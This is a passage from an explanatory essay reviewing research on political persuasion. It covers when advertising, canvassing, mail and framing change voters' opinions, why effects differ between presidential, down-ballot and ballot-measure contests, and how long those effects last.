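| Lottery money for crime prevention | 20 | 2.7 |
| Deducting federal income tax from state taxable income | 26 | 2.3 |
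| Longer sentences for drug trafficking and some thefts | 22 | 2.2 |
| How parties nominate candidates | 29 | 2.2 |
| Teachers' pay based on performance | 22 | 1.8 |
| Exemptions from building permits | 8 | 1.7 |
| Majority rule in property tax elections | 12 | 1.6 |
| Who may vote in school board elections | 41 | 0.4 |
| When new electoral districts take effect | 49 | −0.25 |

Every vote that changes sides alters the margin by two, so an effect of 2 or 3 points shifts the margin by 4 to 6 points. On the first measure in the table, the guide shifted the margin by 5.6 points in the precincts that received it. The statewide margin was 1 point, and a guide sent to every household could decide a contest that close.

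The results across measures do not fit the idea that people are easiest to persuade on the subjects they know least about. The guide moved votes by at least 2 points on crime, taxes and teaching in English, which are familiar subjects. It moved votes least on school board elections and the timing of new districts, which sound like the dullest and most technical measures.

Those two measures were also the only ones that nobody seriously contested. Most voters already agreed about them, which left fewer people to win over. Readers may also have skipped those entries, in which case the entries went unread rather than failing to persuade. The effects for the ten contested measures are all within about a point of each other, so opinions on familiar subjects were not clearly easier to change than opinions on obscure ones.

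The guide had an unusually good chance of influencing votes because it reached voters at about the same time as their ballots, which Oregon mails. Voters could fill in their ballots with the guide beside them, and could copy its recommendations without reading its arguments.

### Television advertising in presidential primaries

If persuasion is easier because the party label is missing, advertising should work much better in a presidential primary than in a general election, even though voters already know the leading candidates. Bird and Peress (2025) tested this in *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections*, using surveys of more than 800,000 people to study the campaigns from 2000 to 2016.

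Bird and Peress study advertisements that reached people by accident. Comparing places with many and few advertisements would be misleading, because candidates choose where to advertise according to how well they are already doing. But American television markets cross state borders, so in late February 2016 viewers in Maryland, whose primary was on 26 April, could see advertisements meant for Virginia, which voted on 1 March. The candidates were not yet trying to win Maryland, so its viewers' exposure had little to do with how the race there was going.

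They express the results as the effect of ten extra advertisements per person, which is more than most candidates bought in a whole primary campaign. In a close two-candidate race, ten positive advertisements would raise a candidate's vote share by 1.7 to 3.0 points, and ten attacks on the opponent would raise it by 0.4 to 4.1 points. The ranges reflect different rules for deciding which viewers counted as accidental.

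Bird and Peress calculate from earlier research that the same amount of advertising in a general election gains 1.5 points based on one study, or between 4.2 and 5.8 based on another. They consider the second study more comparable because it also measured advertising over about four weeks. They conclude that advertising is, if anything, somewhat less effective in primaries.

This counts against the label theory, but not decisively. The comparison depends on the general-election figures, and Sides and colleagues found much smaller effects in general elections than either of these studies did. Compared with their results, primaries would look like the easier setting for persuasion. The accidental viewers were also at least two weeks away from voting, and many may not have started paying attention.

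Bird and Peress also found that candidates who were low in the polls often gained support when a rival attacked them. The attacks barely changed how much people liked these candidates, but in surveys from 2000 and 2004, people who had seen attacks on long-shot candidates rated those candidates' chances more highly. Being attacked apparently made them look like serious contenders. So when voters cannot choose by party, some choose partly by who seems able to win. This may explain why removing the label had so little effect. A frontrunner's lead in the polls may make her supporters harder to persuade, much as a party label would.

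### Missing labels or missing information

Presidential primaries suggest that voters who know the candidates well are not easy to persuade, even without party labels. The vote on collective bargaining suggests that persuasion can work even when voters already have information, because canvassers gained 6.5 points after a highly visible campaign on a familiar subject. Kalla and Broockman can explain the collective bargaining result more easily than the primary results.

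They also examined whether general elections were hard to influence only because voters had already heard from so many campaigns. In their 2016 election-day survey, just 24 percent of people whom their partner had not canvassed remembered anyone else contacting them in person, so most of the canvassers' visits were the first a voter had received. But 92 percent of the same people remembered television advertising, and they could already have heard all the canvassers' arguments that way. The survey therefore does not separate the effect of the party label from the effect of having already heard the arguments.

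New information can sometimes overcome a party label. In the 2008 Senate race in Oregon, an advocacy group identified voters who supported abortion rights, many of whom did not know that the Republican senator did not consistently support those rights. Three mailings and a phone call corrected the mistake and raised support for his Democratic opponent by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 6.6, despite the party labels on the ballot. Kalla and Broockman consider this a rare exception, because the group had to survey voters individually to find the right ones, and because it is unusual for a senator to differ so much from his state on an issue so important to voters. They also warn that the result could be a fluke. If it is real, these voters still took considerations other than party into account, and had been missing a fact that gave them a reason to vote against the senator.

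Voters can have other cues when a ballot measure carries no party label. In 1994 the political scientist Arthur Lupia published a survey of Californians who had voted on five rival measures to reform car insurance. The measures were long and complicated, and few people understood them in detail. But voters who knew little about the measures voted much as well-informed people did if they knew which ones the insurance industry supported. They used the industry's position roughly as voters use a party label in a general election.

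Lupia's finding suggests that the Oregon guide may have persuaded few people about sentencing or taxes, and instead told them which side a group they trusted was on. If endorsements work like party labels, the first one to reach a voter should have a large effect and make later leaflets less effective. Lupia's survey cannot show this, because people who had learned the industry's position may have differed from those who had not, and he did not measure how either group responded to campaigning. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of voters who supports a measure and then canvassing everyone, but none of the experiments Kalla and Broockman collected did so.

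## Lesser-known candidates in down-ballot races

In a general election, candidates for state treasurer have party labels, just as presidential candidates do, but voters know much less about them. If campaigns persuade more people in the treasurer's race, this lack of information is the most likely reason, because the candidates in both races have party labels.

Voters know much less about congressional candidates than about presidential ones. Sides and colleagues averaged answers to the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, from presidential election years between 2000 and 2016. About 1 percent of respondents could not rate how warmly they felt towards a presidential candidate, compared with 20 percent for a Senate candidate and 31 percent for a House candidate. Those who could give a rating also felt less strongly about lesser-known candidates, giving extreme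 ratings to 21 percent of presidential candidates but only 8 percent of House candidates.

Sides and colleagues also cite research showing that this gap has grown. Between 1947 and 1989, the share of Americans who could name the vice-president rose, while the share who could name both their senators fell. The political scientist Daniel Hopkins found that the share who could name their governor fell from 87 percent in 1947 to 66 percent in 2007. Sides and colleagues think shrinking news coverage of state and local politics is a likely cause. They cite work by Danny Hayes and Jennifer Lawless that links voters' knowledge of congressional candidates to how much the local news covers the campaign.

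A television advertisement may therefore be the first thing a voter hears about a candidate for treasurer, and it should meet little inertial resistance.

### Comparing neighbouring counties

Sides and colleagues tested this prediction on more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018: five presidential elections, 331 Senate races, 226 races for governor, 3,859 House races and 237 races for attorney general or treasurer. For each county, they counted how many times television stations aired advertisements for each party's candidate in the last 64 days of the campaign, then subtracted the Republican total from the Democratic one to get the Democratic lead in airings.

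Campaigns choose where to advertise, so simply comparing counties with large and small advertising leads is a problem, as it was for Bird and Peress in primaries. In presidential races, that comparison suggests that a lead of 100 airings adds 0.158 points to the Democratic share of the vote. The estimate fell to 0.043 points when Sides and colleagues compared each county with itself in other years, and to 0.027 when they also allowed for whatever else was happening in each state in each year.

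Even this figure could be too high if campaigns knew from private polls which parts of a state were moving their way. Sides and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties in the same state that receive their television from different cities. In Pennsylvania, for example, Indiana County and Cambria County are both largely rural, and both gave the Republican Mitt Romney about 58 percent of the vote in 2012. Indiana County is in the Pittsburgh television market, while Cambria County is in the Johnstown–Altoona market. Their voters choose between the same candidates for governor after seeing different numbers of advertisements. Campaigns are unlikely to have chosen those numbers with either county in mind, since most of a market's voters live elsewhere.

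Suppose Democrats usually do 2 points better in Cambria County than in Indiana County. One year, their lead in ad airings is 500 larger than usual in Indiana County but normal in Cambria County, and the gap in the Democratic vote between the counties narrows to 1.7 points. The extra 500 airings would then be worth 0.3 points, or 0.06 points per 100 airings. These numbers are invented, but Sides and colleagues in effect averaged thousands of such comparisons.

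Sides and colleagues also ran a placebo test, checking whether advertising in a later election appeared to affect the result of an earlier one. Advertisements from 2012 cannot have changed votes in 2008, so an apparent effect would mean that some slower trend was driving both the advertising and the vote. They found no such effect. The test would not catch a sudden change in one county of a pair in the same year as the advertising, such as a burst of favourable local news.

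The table gives their results for border counties. The last two columns show the standard deviation of the lead in airings and the effect of moving from three standard deviations below the average lead to three above it.

| Office | Effect of a 100-airing lead (points) | Standard error | Typical variation in the lead (airings) | Effect across the realistic range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | 0.005 | 468 | 0.5 |
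| Senate | 0.038 | 0.007 | 434 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.055 | 0.010 | 409 | 1.35 |
| House | 0.084 | 0.022 | 175 | 0.9 |
| Attorney general | 0.192 | 0.031 | 140 | 1.6 |
| Treasurer | 0.352 | 0.056 | 70 | 1.5 |

Each estimate is at least three and a half times its standard error, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between president and treasurer. The order of the offices in the middle is less certain. For example, the House estimate exceeds the estimate for governors by only slightly more than the standard error of the difference.

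### What the 19-fold ratio means

An advertisement appears to raise a candidate's share of the vote about 19 times as much in a race for treasurer as in a presidential race. But stations in a typical border county aired about 2,800 presidential advertisements and only about 160 for both candidates for treasurer together. A lead of 100 airings is therefore small in a presidential race, while a candidate for treasurer with that lead has probably aired several times as many advertisements as her opponent.

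This is why the last column of the table is a better guide to what advertising can do in practice. Across the realistic range, advertising shifts the result by about 0.5 points in a presidential race and three times as much, 1.5 points, in a treasurer's race. Very few counties are close to either end of that range, however. A difference of one standard deviation in advertising shifts the result by about 0.08 points for president and 0.25 for treasurer.

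The cost of a vote also varies less than the ratio suggests. Sides and colleagues estimate that an extra vote costs about $365 in advertising in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. A $2 million advertising advantage in a Senate race would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a few recent contests.

Voters may respond to each side's share of the advertising they see rather than to the number of advertisements. A lead of 100 airings is about 4 percent of all airings in the presidential race and about 60 percent in the treasurer's race. Dividing the effects by these percentages gives about 0.005 points for each percent in both races, so the treasurer's race would be no easier to influence. On the same measure, advertising would work best in races for governor, which doesn't fit an explanation based on how well voters know the candidates.

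This calculation is rough because it uses averages that hide big differences between counties. Sides and colleagues also found that each additional ad in a candidate's lead over an opponent had about the same effect as the last, except at very high volumes. If presidential ads had weak effects because voters saw so many of them, the effect of each additional ad should probably have declined more clearly. But they did not observe obscure candidates advertising as heavily as presidential ones, so they could not fully separate the effect of voters knowing little about a candidate from the effect of seeing few ads.

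Party labels may also matter less in some races than in others. A Republican who would never vote for a Democratic president might not mind a Democratic treasurer. If so, weaker party loyalty would explain part of the difference, even though the labels on the ballot are the same.

### Changing minds or changing who votes

Advertising could raise a candidate's share of the vote without persuading anyone, by getting more of her party's supporters to the polls. Sides and colleagues point out that the effects should then be about equal for every office, and that advertising for one office should help the party's candidates for the others. A Democrat who turned out because of a presidential advertisement, for example, would probably also vote for the Democratic candidate for treasurer.

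Neither happens in the border counties, where the effects differ greatly between offices and advertising for one race has no clear effect on the others. Sides and colleagues also used official voting records from 2008 to 2018 to check whether a lead in airings changed the gap between Democratic and Republican turnout. Across all counties, a Democratic lead of 100 airings raised the party's turnout advantage by 0.015 points. In border counties, the estimate was 0.002 points, with a standard error of the same size.

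A large experiment on online advertising partly supports this. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, studied an $8.9 million programme that tried for eight months to turn voters in five battleground states against Donald Trump in 2020. The programme had no detectable effect on average turnout. They found some evidence that it affected turnout differently among likely Trump supporters and opponents, which suggests that advertising can sometimes change which party's voters turn up.

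Surveys provide more direct evidence of persuasion. In the American National Election Study, people rated how warmly they felt towards each candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. Where the Democratic House candidate had a lead of 100 ad airings over the Republican, the gap between their ratings was about half a point more favourable to the Democrat. The difference was about a quarter of a point for Senate candidates and practically zero for presidential candidates. Advertising also reduced the number of people who could not rate the candidates, mostly in House and Senate races.

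These survey results are correlations, and they don't extend to treasurers or attorneys general. A similar test of whether advertising made voters see a candidate's ideology as closer to their own gave less clear results, and chance could explain its estimates for House and presidential candidates. The evidence against a turnout explanation is stronger than the evidence about what changed in voters' minds.

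### Gaps in knowledge within a single race

A treasurer's race differs from a presidential race in many ways, but voters can also know more about one candidate than another in the same race. In the 2020 presidential election, Trump had been president for almost four years, and voters knew less about Joe Biden. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, used this difference to compare two explanations for why campaigns often fail. Voters might stay loyal to their party whatever they hear, or they might respond to information roughly as a Bayesian would and have little left to learn.

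They tested more than 400 messages in four survey experiments with 113,742 participants during the campaign. If party loyalty were the only obstacle, a message about Biden should do no better than a similar one about Trump, because the same voters would have to cross the same party line in either case. If missing information matters, messages about Biden, whom voters knew less about, should have larger effects. Sides and colleagues cite an early version of this work as evidence that advertising may do more to change views of the lesser-known candidate, even in a presidential race.

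This comparison keeps the office, the labels and the date the same, which the advertising study could not do. However, voters knew a lot about Trump and also felt unusually strongly about him. Motivated reasoning would also make opinions of him hard to change, so the comparison does not prove that people update as Bayesians. These were survey experiments, so effects in a real campaign would probably be smaller.

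Real voters can also know a politician well but lack one important fact, as in the Oregon Senate race described earlier. *Can Inaccurate Beliefs About Incumbents be Changed?* (Rogers and Nickerson, 2013) found that the mailings and phone call about abortion rights lastingly corrected the beliefs of one-third of the people who had been wrong about the senator's position.

His opponent gained 3.9 points on average, but the effect on voters who learned something must have been much larger. Suppose half of the voters in the experiment began with the wrong belief. Correcting a third of them would mean correcting about one in six voters overall. If the campaign worked only by correcting that belief, nearly a quarter of the voters it corrected must have changed their vote (3.9 ÷ 16.7 = 0.23).

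The race was contested and not obscure, which suggests that persuasion depends on whether a message tells people something they care about and did not already know. A campaign has more such facts to choose from when a candidate is unknown, but a dull fact about an unknown treasurer may change fewer votes than a surprising one about a famous senator.

### Advertisements that few people notice

Even a useful fact has no effect if nobody notices it. In 2012, David Broockman and the political scientist Donald Green tested whether Facebook advertisements could make two candidates better known or better liked. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes one as a little-known Republican running for a state legislature and the other as a viable Democrat running for Congress in its summary, *Do Online Advertisements Increase Name Recognition or Favorability of Political Candidates*.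 Each campaign bought a week of heavy advertising aimed at randomly chosen parts of the electorate. The researchers then measured opinion through telephone surveys that appeared unrelated to the advertisements.

Under the theory, at least the Republican should have gained. Kalla and Broockman put the effect on Facebook users' opinion of him at 0.0 points (standard error 2.0). For the Democrat, the effect on the share of users with a positive impression was 1.1 points (standard error 3.0). Both candidates lost by 20 points or more.

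J-PAL reports that in one comparison, voters assigned to the advertising were 5.3 percentage points more likely to remember seeing it. If only 5.3 percent of voters took in a message and each of them moved by 15 points, as Sam did in the earlier example, average opinion would move by 0.8 points, too little for either experiment to detect. The results therefore show that obscurity does not guarantee a large effect, but the few people who noticed the advertisements may still have changed their minds.

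Haenschen (2022) lists other American experiments that also found no effect of Facebook advertising on turnout, Democratic vote share, name recognition or favourability. She mentions a German study as a possible exception, but Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) note that its estimates were not distinguishable from zero. They also write that Facebook advertising seems especially attractive to down-ballot candidates because it is cheap to start and easy to target. The candidates with the most to gain from becoming known may therefore be relying on advertisements that most voters scroll past.

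### The conflict with field experiments

Kalla and Broockman report that campaign contact in general elections has no average effect at any level of government. Their theory predicts this because even an obscure candidate has a party label. Their result conflicts with that of Sides and colleagues, who find small effects at every level that grow as the office becomes more obscure.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the field experiments in down-ballot races are too imprecise to detect effects of the size that Sides and colleagues found. These examples come from Kalla and Broockman's appendix and measure the effects of contact in the last weeks of general elections.

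| Race | Type of contact | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general, Kansas | Mail | 13.8 | −21.7 to 49.3 |
| State assembly, New Jersey | Mail | 1.6 | −5.5 to 8.7 |
| Mayor, Connecticut | Mail | 4.2 | −0.7 to 9.1 |
| State senate, three seats | Mail | 1.1 | −2.8 to 5.0 |
| State house, Michigan | Phone calls | −4.2 | −14.6 to 6.2 |
| State house, Ohio | Visits | 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 |

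All six intervals include both zero and 1.5 points, the most that television advertising could plausibly gain a candidate for treasurer. Only the Kansas experiment covered an office in the last two rows of the advertising table, and its interval is 71 points wide, so we can't tell from it whether mail works well, badly or not at all in such races.

The evidence may be even weaker than it looks in the appendix. For a mail experiment in three North Carolina legislative races, Kalla and Broockman list an effect of almost exactly zero with a standard error of 1.4 points. That figure appears to cover only the voters who got the mail, leaving out the uncertainty from the comparison group of only 180 people. Including both groups raises the standard error to about 4 points. The much more precise experiments are mostly about presidents, senators and governors, whom voters already know.

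The amount of exposure also matters, because most field experiments measure the effect of a single extra contact, while Sides and colleagues measure the effect of differences in advertising over two months. They estimate that each airing in the 2012 presidential race added 3 to 4 gross rating points, where 100 points means that the average person sees an advertisement once. So 100 extra airings mean about three or four extra viewings per person. If audiences were similar in other races, each extra viewing would add about 0.005 percentage points for a presidential candidate and 0.1 for a candidate for treasurer. Effects this small would be consistent with Kalla and Broockman's pooled estimate for mail and advertising, whose interval includes gains of up to 0.8 percentage points.

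The medium may explain some of the remaining difference. Television reaches people who throw away leaflets and don't answer the door. But the few randomised television tests that Kalla and Broockman found don't show that television ads have large, lasting effects. About ten months before the 2006 election for governor of Texas, the equivalent of ten viewings per person raised the advertised candidate's support by 5.4 points. A week later the estimated effect was −0.2 points, with a standard error of 1.4. A less rigorous analysis of the same campaign closer to the election gave an estimate of 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.8. A randomised test in four states during the 2016 presidential race gave an estimate of −0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.9.

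The estimate from Sides and colleagues for governors implies that ten viewings per person would add less than 0.2 points on election day, which is compatible with both later Texas figures. They too found that summer advertisements had no effect on the result, while those from September and October did. This suggests that early advertising fades, as Kalla and Broockman argue, but that some advertising close to the vote still works, which should be very difficult according to Kalla and Broockman's theory.

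The apparent effect of television advertising could also come from mail, because campaigns that advertise heavily in a television market may send more mail there too, and comparing border counties would not separate the two. Kalla and Broockman found that mail has almost no effect, so it cannot explain much of television's apparent effect, but candidate visits or extra local news coverage might. Sides and colleagues' estimates for presidential races barely changed when they accounted for local campaign offices, but they did not report the same check for down-ballot races.

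Advertising probably has a small effect in general elections and a larger one when voters know little about the candidates. A direct experimental test would be difficult because researchers comparing the answers of two groups of voters in a close race would need about 320,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.35 points.

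## Policy questions before and after the public hears the arguments

Unlike a race for state treasurer, which is over in a few months, a policy question can stay in politics for decades. It may start out discussed only by specialists and end up with every party taking a position on it. If unfamiliarity makes opinions easier to change, the same argument should persuade more people early on than later. However, most of the evidence comes from studies that compare different questions at one moment or follow one question for a few weeks or months.

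### Framing important and unimportant issues

Many of these studies are about *framing*, presenting an issue so that some considerations stand out more than others. One politician might present a welfare proposal as a way to fight poverty, while another presents it as a strain on public finances. The framing effect is the difference in opinion between people who read one version and those who read the other. When the two versions move opinion in opposite directions, this difference can be about twice the persuasion effect of either version alone.

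In *Issue importance as a moderator of framing effects* (2009), Sophie Lecheler, Claes de Vreese and Rune Slothuus tested whether framing works better on some issues than on others. They ran two survey experiments with 1,821 participants in total, one about welfare, an issue of high public importance, and one about trade, an issue of low importance. The frames had no effect on opinions about welfare. In her doctoral thesis, *Framing politics* (2010), Lecheler describes the effects on opinions about trade as "rather large".

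On trade, the frames changed the opinions of people who found the issue personally important almost as much as those of people who did not. Personal importance mostly affected how the frames worked. They tended to change how much weight people who cared about the issue gave to beliefs they already had, while changing what the others believed.

Participants who cared about trade were not hard to persuade, so caring about an issue was not enough to protect an opinion. Something about welfare as a public issue seems to have made opinions on it harder to change, perhaps because everyone had already heard the arguments. But the comparison covers only two issues, which differ in many ways besides their importance. A weak pair of welfare frames would also have produced this result, and recruiting more participants would not have ruled that out.

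Frames may also work on unfamiliar issues mainly because they contain information. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2015 paper by Thomas Leeper and Slothuus, who found that new information about a choice can change people's attitudes, but that emphasising part of what they already know does little. Similarly, in another experiment in Lecheler's thesis, frames changed opinions both by changing what people believed and by changing which beliefs they thought important, but the change in what they believed explained more of the effect.

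In that experiment, participants who knew more about politics responded more strongly to the frames, which does not fit the idea that ignorance makes people persuadable. Slothuus, in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance* (2008), found framing effects among moderately and highly aware people but none among the least aware. The effects appeared among people with strong political values as well as weak ones. Everyone in a survey experiment sees the message, but people may need some background knowledge to work out what an argument about trade implies. The easiest person to persuade may therefore be someone who follows politics fairly well but has not come across the question before.

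### Arguments that people have already heard

Participants in an experiment have already read the news. In *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (2012), Druckman and Leeper argued that researchers often overlook how this earlier exposure, or pretreatment, affects their results. If most participants have already heard and accepted an argument, showing it to them again will change their opinions little. The comparison group will have heard it too, so the two groups will give similar answers.

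Suppose an argument for a new tax raises people's support by 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale the first time they hear it and has no effect after that. The table shows what happens as the argument spreads.

| Share of the public that has already heard the argument | Change in average opinion so far | Effect an experiment would find |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
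| 90% | 9 points | 1 point |

By the last stage, the argument has already moved average opinion on the tax by 9 points. A researcher who first tested the argument at that stage would find an effect of 1 point and might wrongly conclude that people's views were fixed. A small effect on an old question does not show that people were never open to persuasion on it.

The welfare experiment could be an example. So could Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero for general elections, since nearly all the voters they surveyed remembered seeing political advertisements on television. But pretreatment is also an easy way to explain away any experiment that finds no effect. It can hide an effect only if people had already heard the argument, changed their minds because of it, and not changed back by the time of the experiment. If an advertisement's effect disappears within a week, last year's advertisements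 cannot hide the effect of a new one.

Pretreatment is therefore a good explanation for a small effect when the same messages are still arriving every day, as in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, or when people remember what they learned. It is a weaker explanation when the question has been out of the news for years, because many people will have forgotten the arguments, and hearing them again might work almost as well as hearing them for the first time.

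Researchers could test whether pretreatment is responsible by repeating one experiment several times while a question goes from obscure to familiar. If it is, the effect should shrink first among people who follow the news closely, because they hear the arguments first. The effect should also return when somebody finds a new argument. The minimum wage is an old question, but almost every voter could still learn something new from a surprising study of its effects, much as voters in Oregon learned something new from mailings about a senator they already knew.

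### When the parties take sides

New policy questions often start without a party cue. Voters learn which side their party is on once leading politicians announce their positions.

Druckman, Erik Peterson and Slothuus studied how party polarization affects persuasion in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013). Participants read arguments for and against either offshore oil and gas drilling or the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children. The researchers varied the strength of each side's arguments and what participants learned about the parties. Some participants read nothing about the parties, some read that the parties disagreed mildly, with politicians from each party on both sides, and some read that the parties were far apart.

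Participants who read nothing about the parties, or read that the parties disagreed mildly, moved towards the side with the stronger argument. Those who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when the other side had the stronger argument, and were more confident in the opinions they formed.

The experiment separates the effect of party conflict from the effect of an issue's age, because all the participants answered at about the same time and only the description of the parties differed. An argument that persuades people on a new question could therefore become much less persuasive soon after the parties divide over that question, even among people who have never heard the argument. The experiment does not show that opinions on new questions are easier to influence, because neither issue was new.

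Slothuus has also applied the idea of pretreatment to research on party influence. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a random half of participants which party supports a policy, then compare their opinions with those of the other half. But people who follow politics may already know the parties' positions. If so, the experiment will understate how much the parties have shaped opinion. This should be less of a problem on a new question, because participants are less likely to know where the parties stand.

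A Swiss vote shows how little argument can achieve once a question is salient and the parties have fought over it. Bechtel, Hainmueller and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, noted that most evidence for framing came from laboratory experiments on issues people seldom think about. They instead ran a survey experiment during a fierce referendum campaign on immigration policy. According to *Framing Effects*, a summary on Hainmueller's website, voters shown frames and party cues moved towards the side their party attachment already favoured, whichever side the frame or cue supported. So a voter attached to an anti-immigration party might become more opposed to immigration after reading a pro-immigration argument.

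Kalla and Broockman expect persuasion to work on ballot measures because they have no party labels. The Swiss referendum was a ballot measure, but voters did not need a label because the campaign had made the parties' positions obvious. Ballot measures may therefore be open to persuasion only while voters don't know where their party stands.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cuetaking* describes a survey that questioned the same people twice. A party cue was less likely to change someone's position on an issue she already considered important, particularly when the party took a position at odds with its usual ideology. Few people will care about a question in its first weeks, so most should be unusually open to both arguments and party cues. An advocate who persuades many people early on could lose them again when their party takes the other side.

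Party leaders can change opinions even on an old question. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) interviewed the same Danes repeatedly around the time their party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues. The party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, including those who had previously disagreed with the new position. Welfare was an old and prominent subject, like the one on which Lecheler and her colleagues' frames had failed, but the party's new position was news to everyone and came from politicians these voters already trusted.

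### How long the effects last

When a question is new, months or years may pass between a message and any decision, so how long the message's effect lasts matters as well as how large it is at first.

The best-known evidence of decay comes from the television campaign for Texas governor Rick Perry described earlier, whose effect of 5.4 points vanished within a week. In *How Large and Long-Lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomly chose when the advertisements would start in each television market and how many would run. Meanwhile, about 1,000 registered voters a day answered a telephone poll.

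Gerber and colleagues thought the advertisements had briefly brought favourable ideas about Perry to mind without changing voters' overall judgement of him. This seems plausible, since Perry had been governor for about five years. The effect might not fade so quickly if an advertisement gave voters their first information about someone or something.

Kalla and Broockman looked for the same pattern in other general elections. Contact long before election day clearly raised support when researchers measured it straight away. The average effect was 3.2 points (95 percent interval 1.3 to 5.0) after excluding one experiment with noisy and conflicting results, almost identical to their average for ballot measures. So a party label does not block persuasion by itself, since voters already know a candidate's party early in a campaign and contact still changes what they tell an interviewer.

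Only two of the earlier studies they collected checked whether these early gains lasted, and in both the gains faded. One was an experiment by David Doherty and Scott Adler, who sent leaflets for the Republican candidates in three state senate races. Kalla and Broockman reanalysed the data, with these results:

| When the leaflets went out | When researchers measured support | Effect (points) | Standard error |
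|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | About 5 days later | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Mid-August | About 65 days later | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| Mid-October | About 5 days later | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The August leaflets worked at first, but their effect was no longer detectable by October. New leaflets in October appeared to have a smaller immediate effect than the August ones. The two later estimates are imprecise, however. The 2-point gap between the immediate effects in August and October is slightly smaller than its standard error, so this experiment alone gives little reason to think that leaflets stopped working as the election approached.

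Kalla and Broockman rely more on consistency across studies. They examined four studies in which the dates of both the contact and the survey varied, and in all four they found effects only when campaigns contacted voters early and researchers measured the result immediately.

They expect early contact to persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures as well, and say that the effect "may decay" before the vote. But they acknowledge that no study had tested this. Their own canvassing before the Philadelphia primary gives only a hint, because the later of its two estimates was too imprecise to rule out a large decline. The missing evidence is important for new questions because the effects of general-election messages could fade for two reasons. People may forget the messages, or party loyalty may regain its influence as the vote approaches. On a question without party positions, the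 effects should last longer if party loyalty is the cause, but fade at much the same rate if forgetting is.

Some policy messages do have lasting effects. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018), in *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, asked people to read one of five opinion articles on subjects such as climate change and a flat-rate income tax. Participants included members of the public and professionals such as journalists and congressional staff. The articles moved opinion by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and much of the effect remained a month later. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts in the direction the article argued.

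David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found an even more durable effect in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). Canvassers in Miami talked to voters for about ten minutes and encouraged them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. They then connected that experience to the way people treat transgender people. For at least three months, these voters were less prejudiced than voters who had a placebo conversation about recycling. The difference was larger than the average decline in Americans' hostility to gay people between 1998 and 2012. Voters in the first group also became more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them arguments against it.

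Transgender rights were fairly new to many voters when the canvassing took place in 2015, which might help explain the result. But climate change and income tax were not new, so an issue does not have to be new for the effect to last. The articles and conversations also took more effort than watching a television advertisement. Readers had to follow an argument for several minutes, and the Miami voters had to talk about their own lives. People may remember conclusions they have worked out for themselves better than they remember a slogan.

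The way researchers measure opinion could exaggerate some of this persistence. In the op-ed study, participants answered the same questions just after reading an article and again weeks later. Some may have remembered their first answers and wanted to be consistent. People may also first take a position on an obscure question when they answer a survey, so answering could itself help to settle their opinions. The Texas poll questioned different voters each day, so nobody had an earlier answer to repeat.

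Framing effects can also outlast the interview. Lecheler questioned participants again a day, a week and two weeks after they had read a news frame, and found that the effect faded surprisingly little. It was most persistent among people with moderate political knowledge.

### Whether it pays to speak first

On a new question, one side often reaches the public before the other. As explained earlier, going first should give that side a lasting advantage if voters practise motivated reasoning, but not if they update as Bayesians and forget nothing.

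In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and Druckman had some participants read opposing messages at the same time and others read them days or weeks apart. The messages were about a proposal to manage urban growth and the Patriot Act, which expanded the American government's surveillance powers after the September 2001 attacks. The messages cancelled out when people read them together, but when time passed between them, most people ended up closer to the one they had read last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

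Suppose half of any effect disappears each week. One side moves average opinion up by 10 points, and the other replies two weeks later with an equally strong message. Only 2.5 points of the first effect remain by then, so the reply leaves opinion 7.5 points below where it started. The reply's effect fades too, and after another two weeks opinion is less than 2 points below its starting level. Speaking last therefore helps mainly when people are about to vote.

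Lecheler found a similar pattern in *What a Difference a Day Made*, a thesis chapter based on an experiment with 1,324 participants. She showed people a second frame 15 minutes to two weeks after the first. When the second frame contradicted the first, it usually influenced their final opinion more than the first did, although in one version of the experiment this happened only if more than a week had passed. When it repeated the first, it made their opinion more stable but mostly did not push it further.

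These results count against a general rule that the first message wins, but there are exceptions. Chong and Druckman found that people who evaluated messages carefully as they read them had more stable opinions and gave more weight to what they had read earlier. Lecheler found that when the delay was short, people with more political knowledge were less swayed by the latest frame. A first message may therefore keep its advantage longer among attentive citizens than among those who barely notice the issue.

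The most important exception for real debates comes from an experiment on health care policy. Participants in experiments normally have to read whatever the researchers give them, but Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let people choose their own information over time. The early frames then dominated, and people rejected the later ones. Repeating the early frame several times had a similar effect. People apparently used their first impression to decide what to read next, and what they read strengthened that impression.

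Outside an experiment, people can usually choose what information to seek, so the first side's advantage may be greater than most studies of message order suggest. But few people look for more information about dialysis clinics. They are more likely to forget the first message and remember the next one that reaches them. Health care and the Patriot Act were also well known at the time of these experiments, so participants had usually heard other messages about them before the researchers' first one. Koehler's experiment with invented scientific issues avoided this problem, and the first message did have the advantage, but the issues were not political.

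An early message on a new policy question is most likely to give its side a lasting advantage if it makes people think, if they hear it again before the other side replies, and if their own party later agrees with it. A campaign on an obscure ballot measure may need none of this, because if the other side never replies, the message only has to last until people vote.

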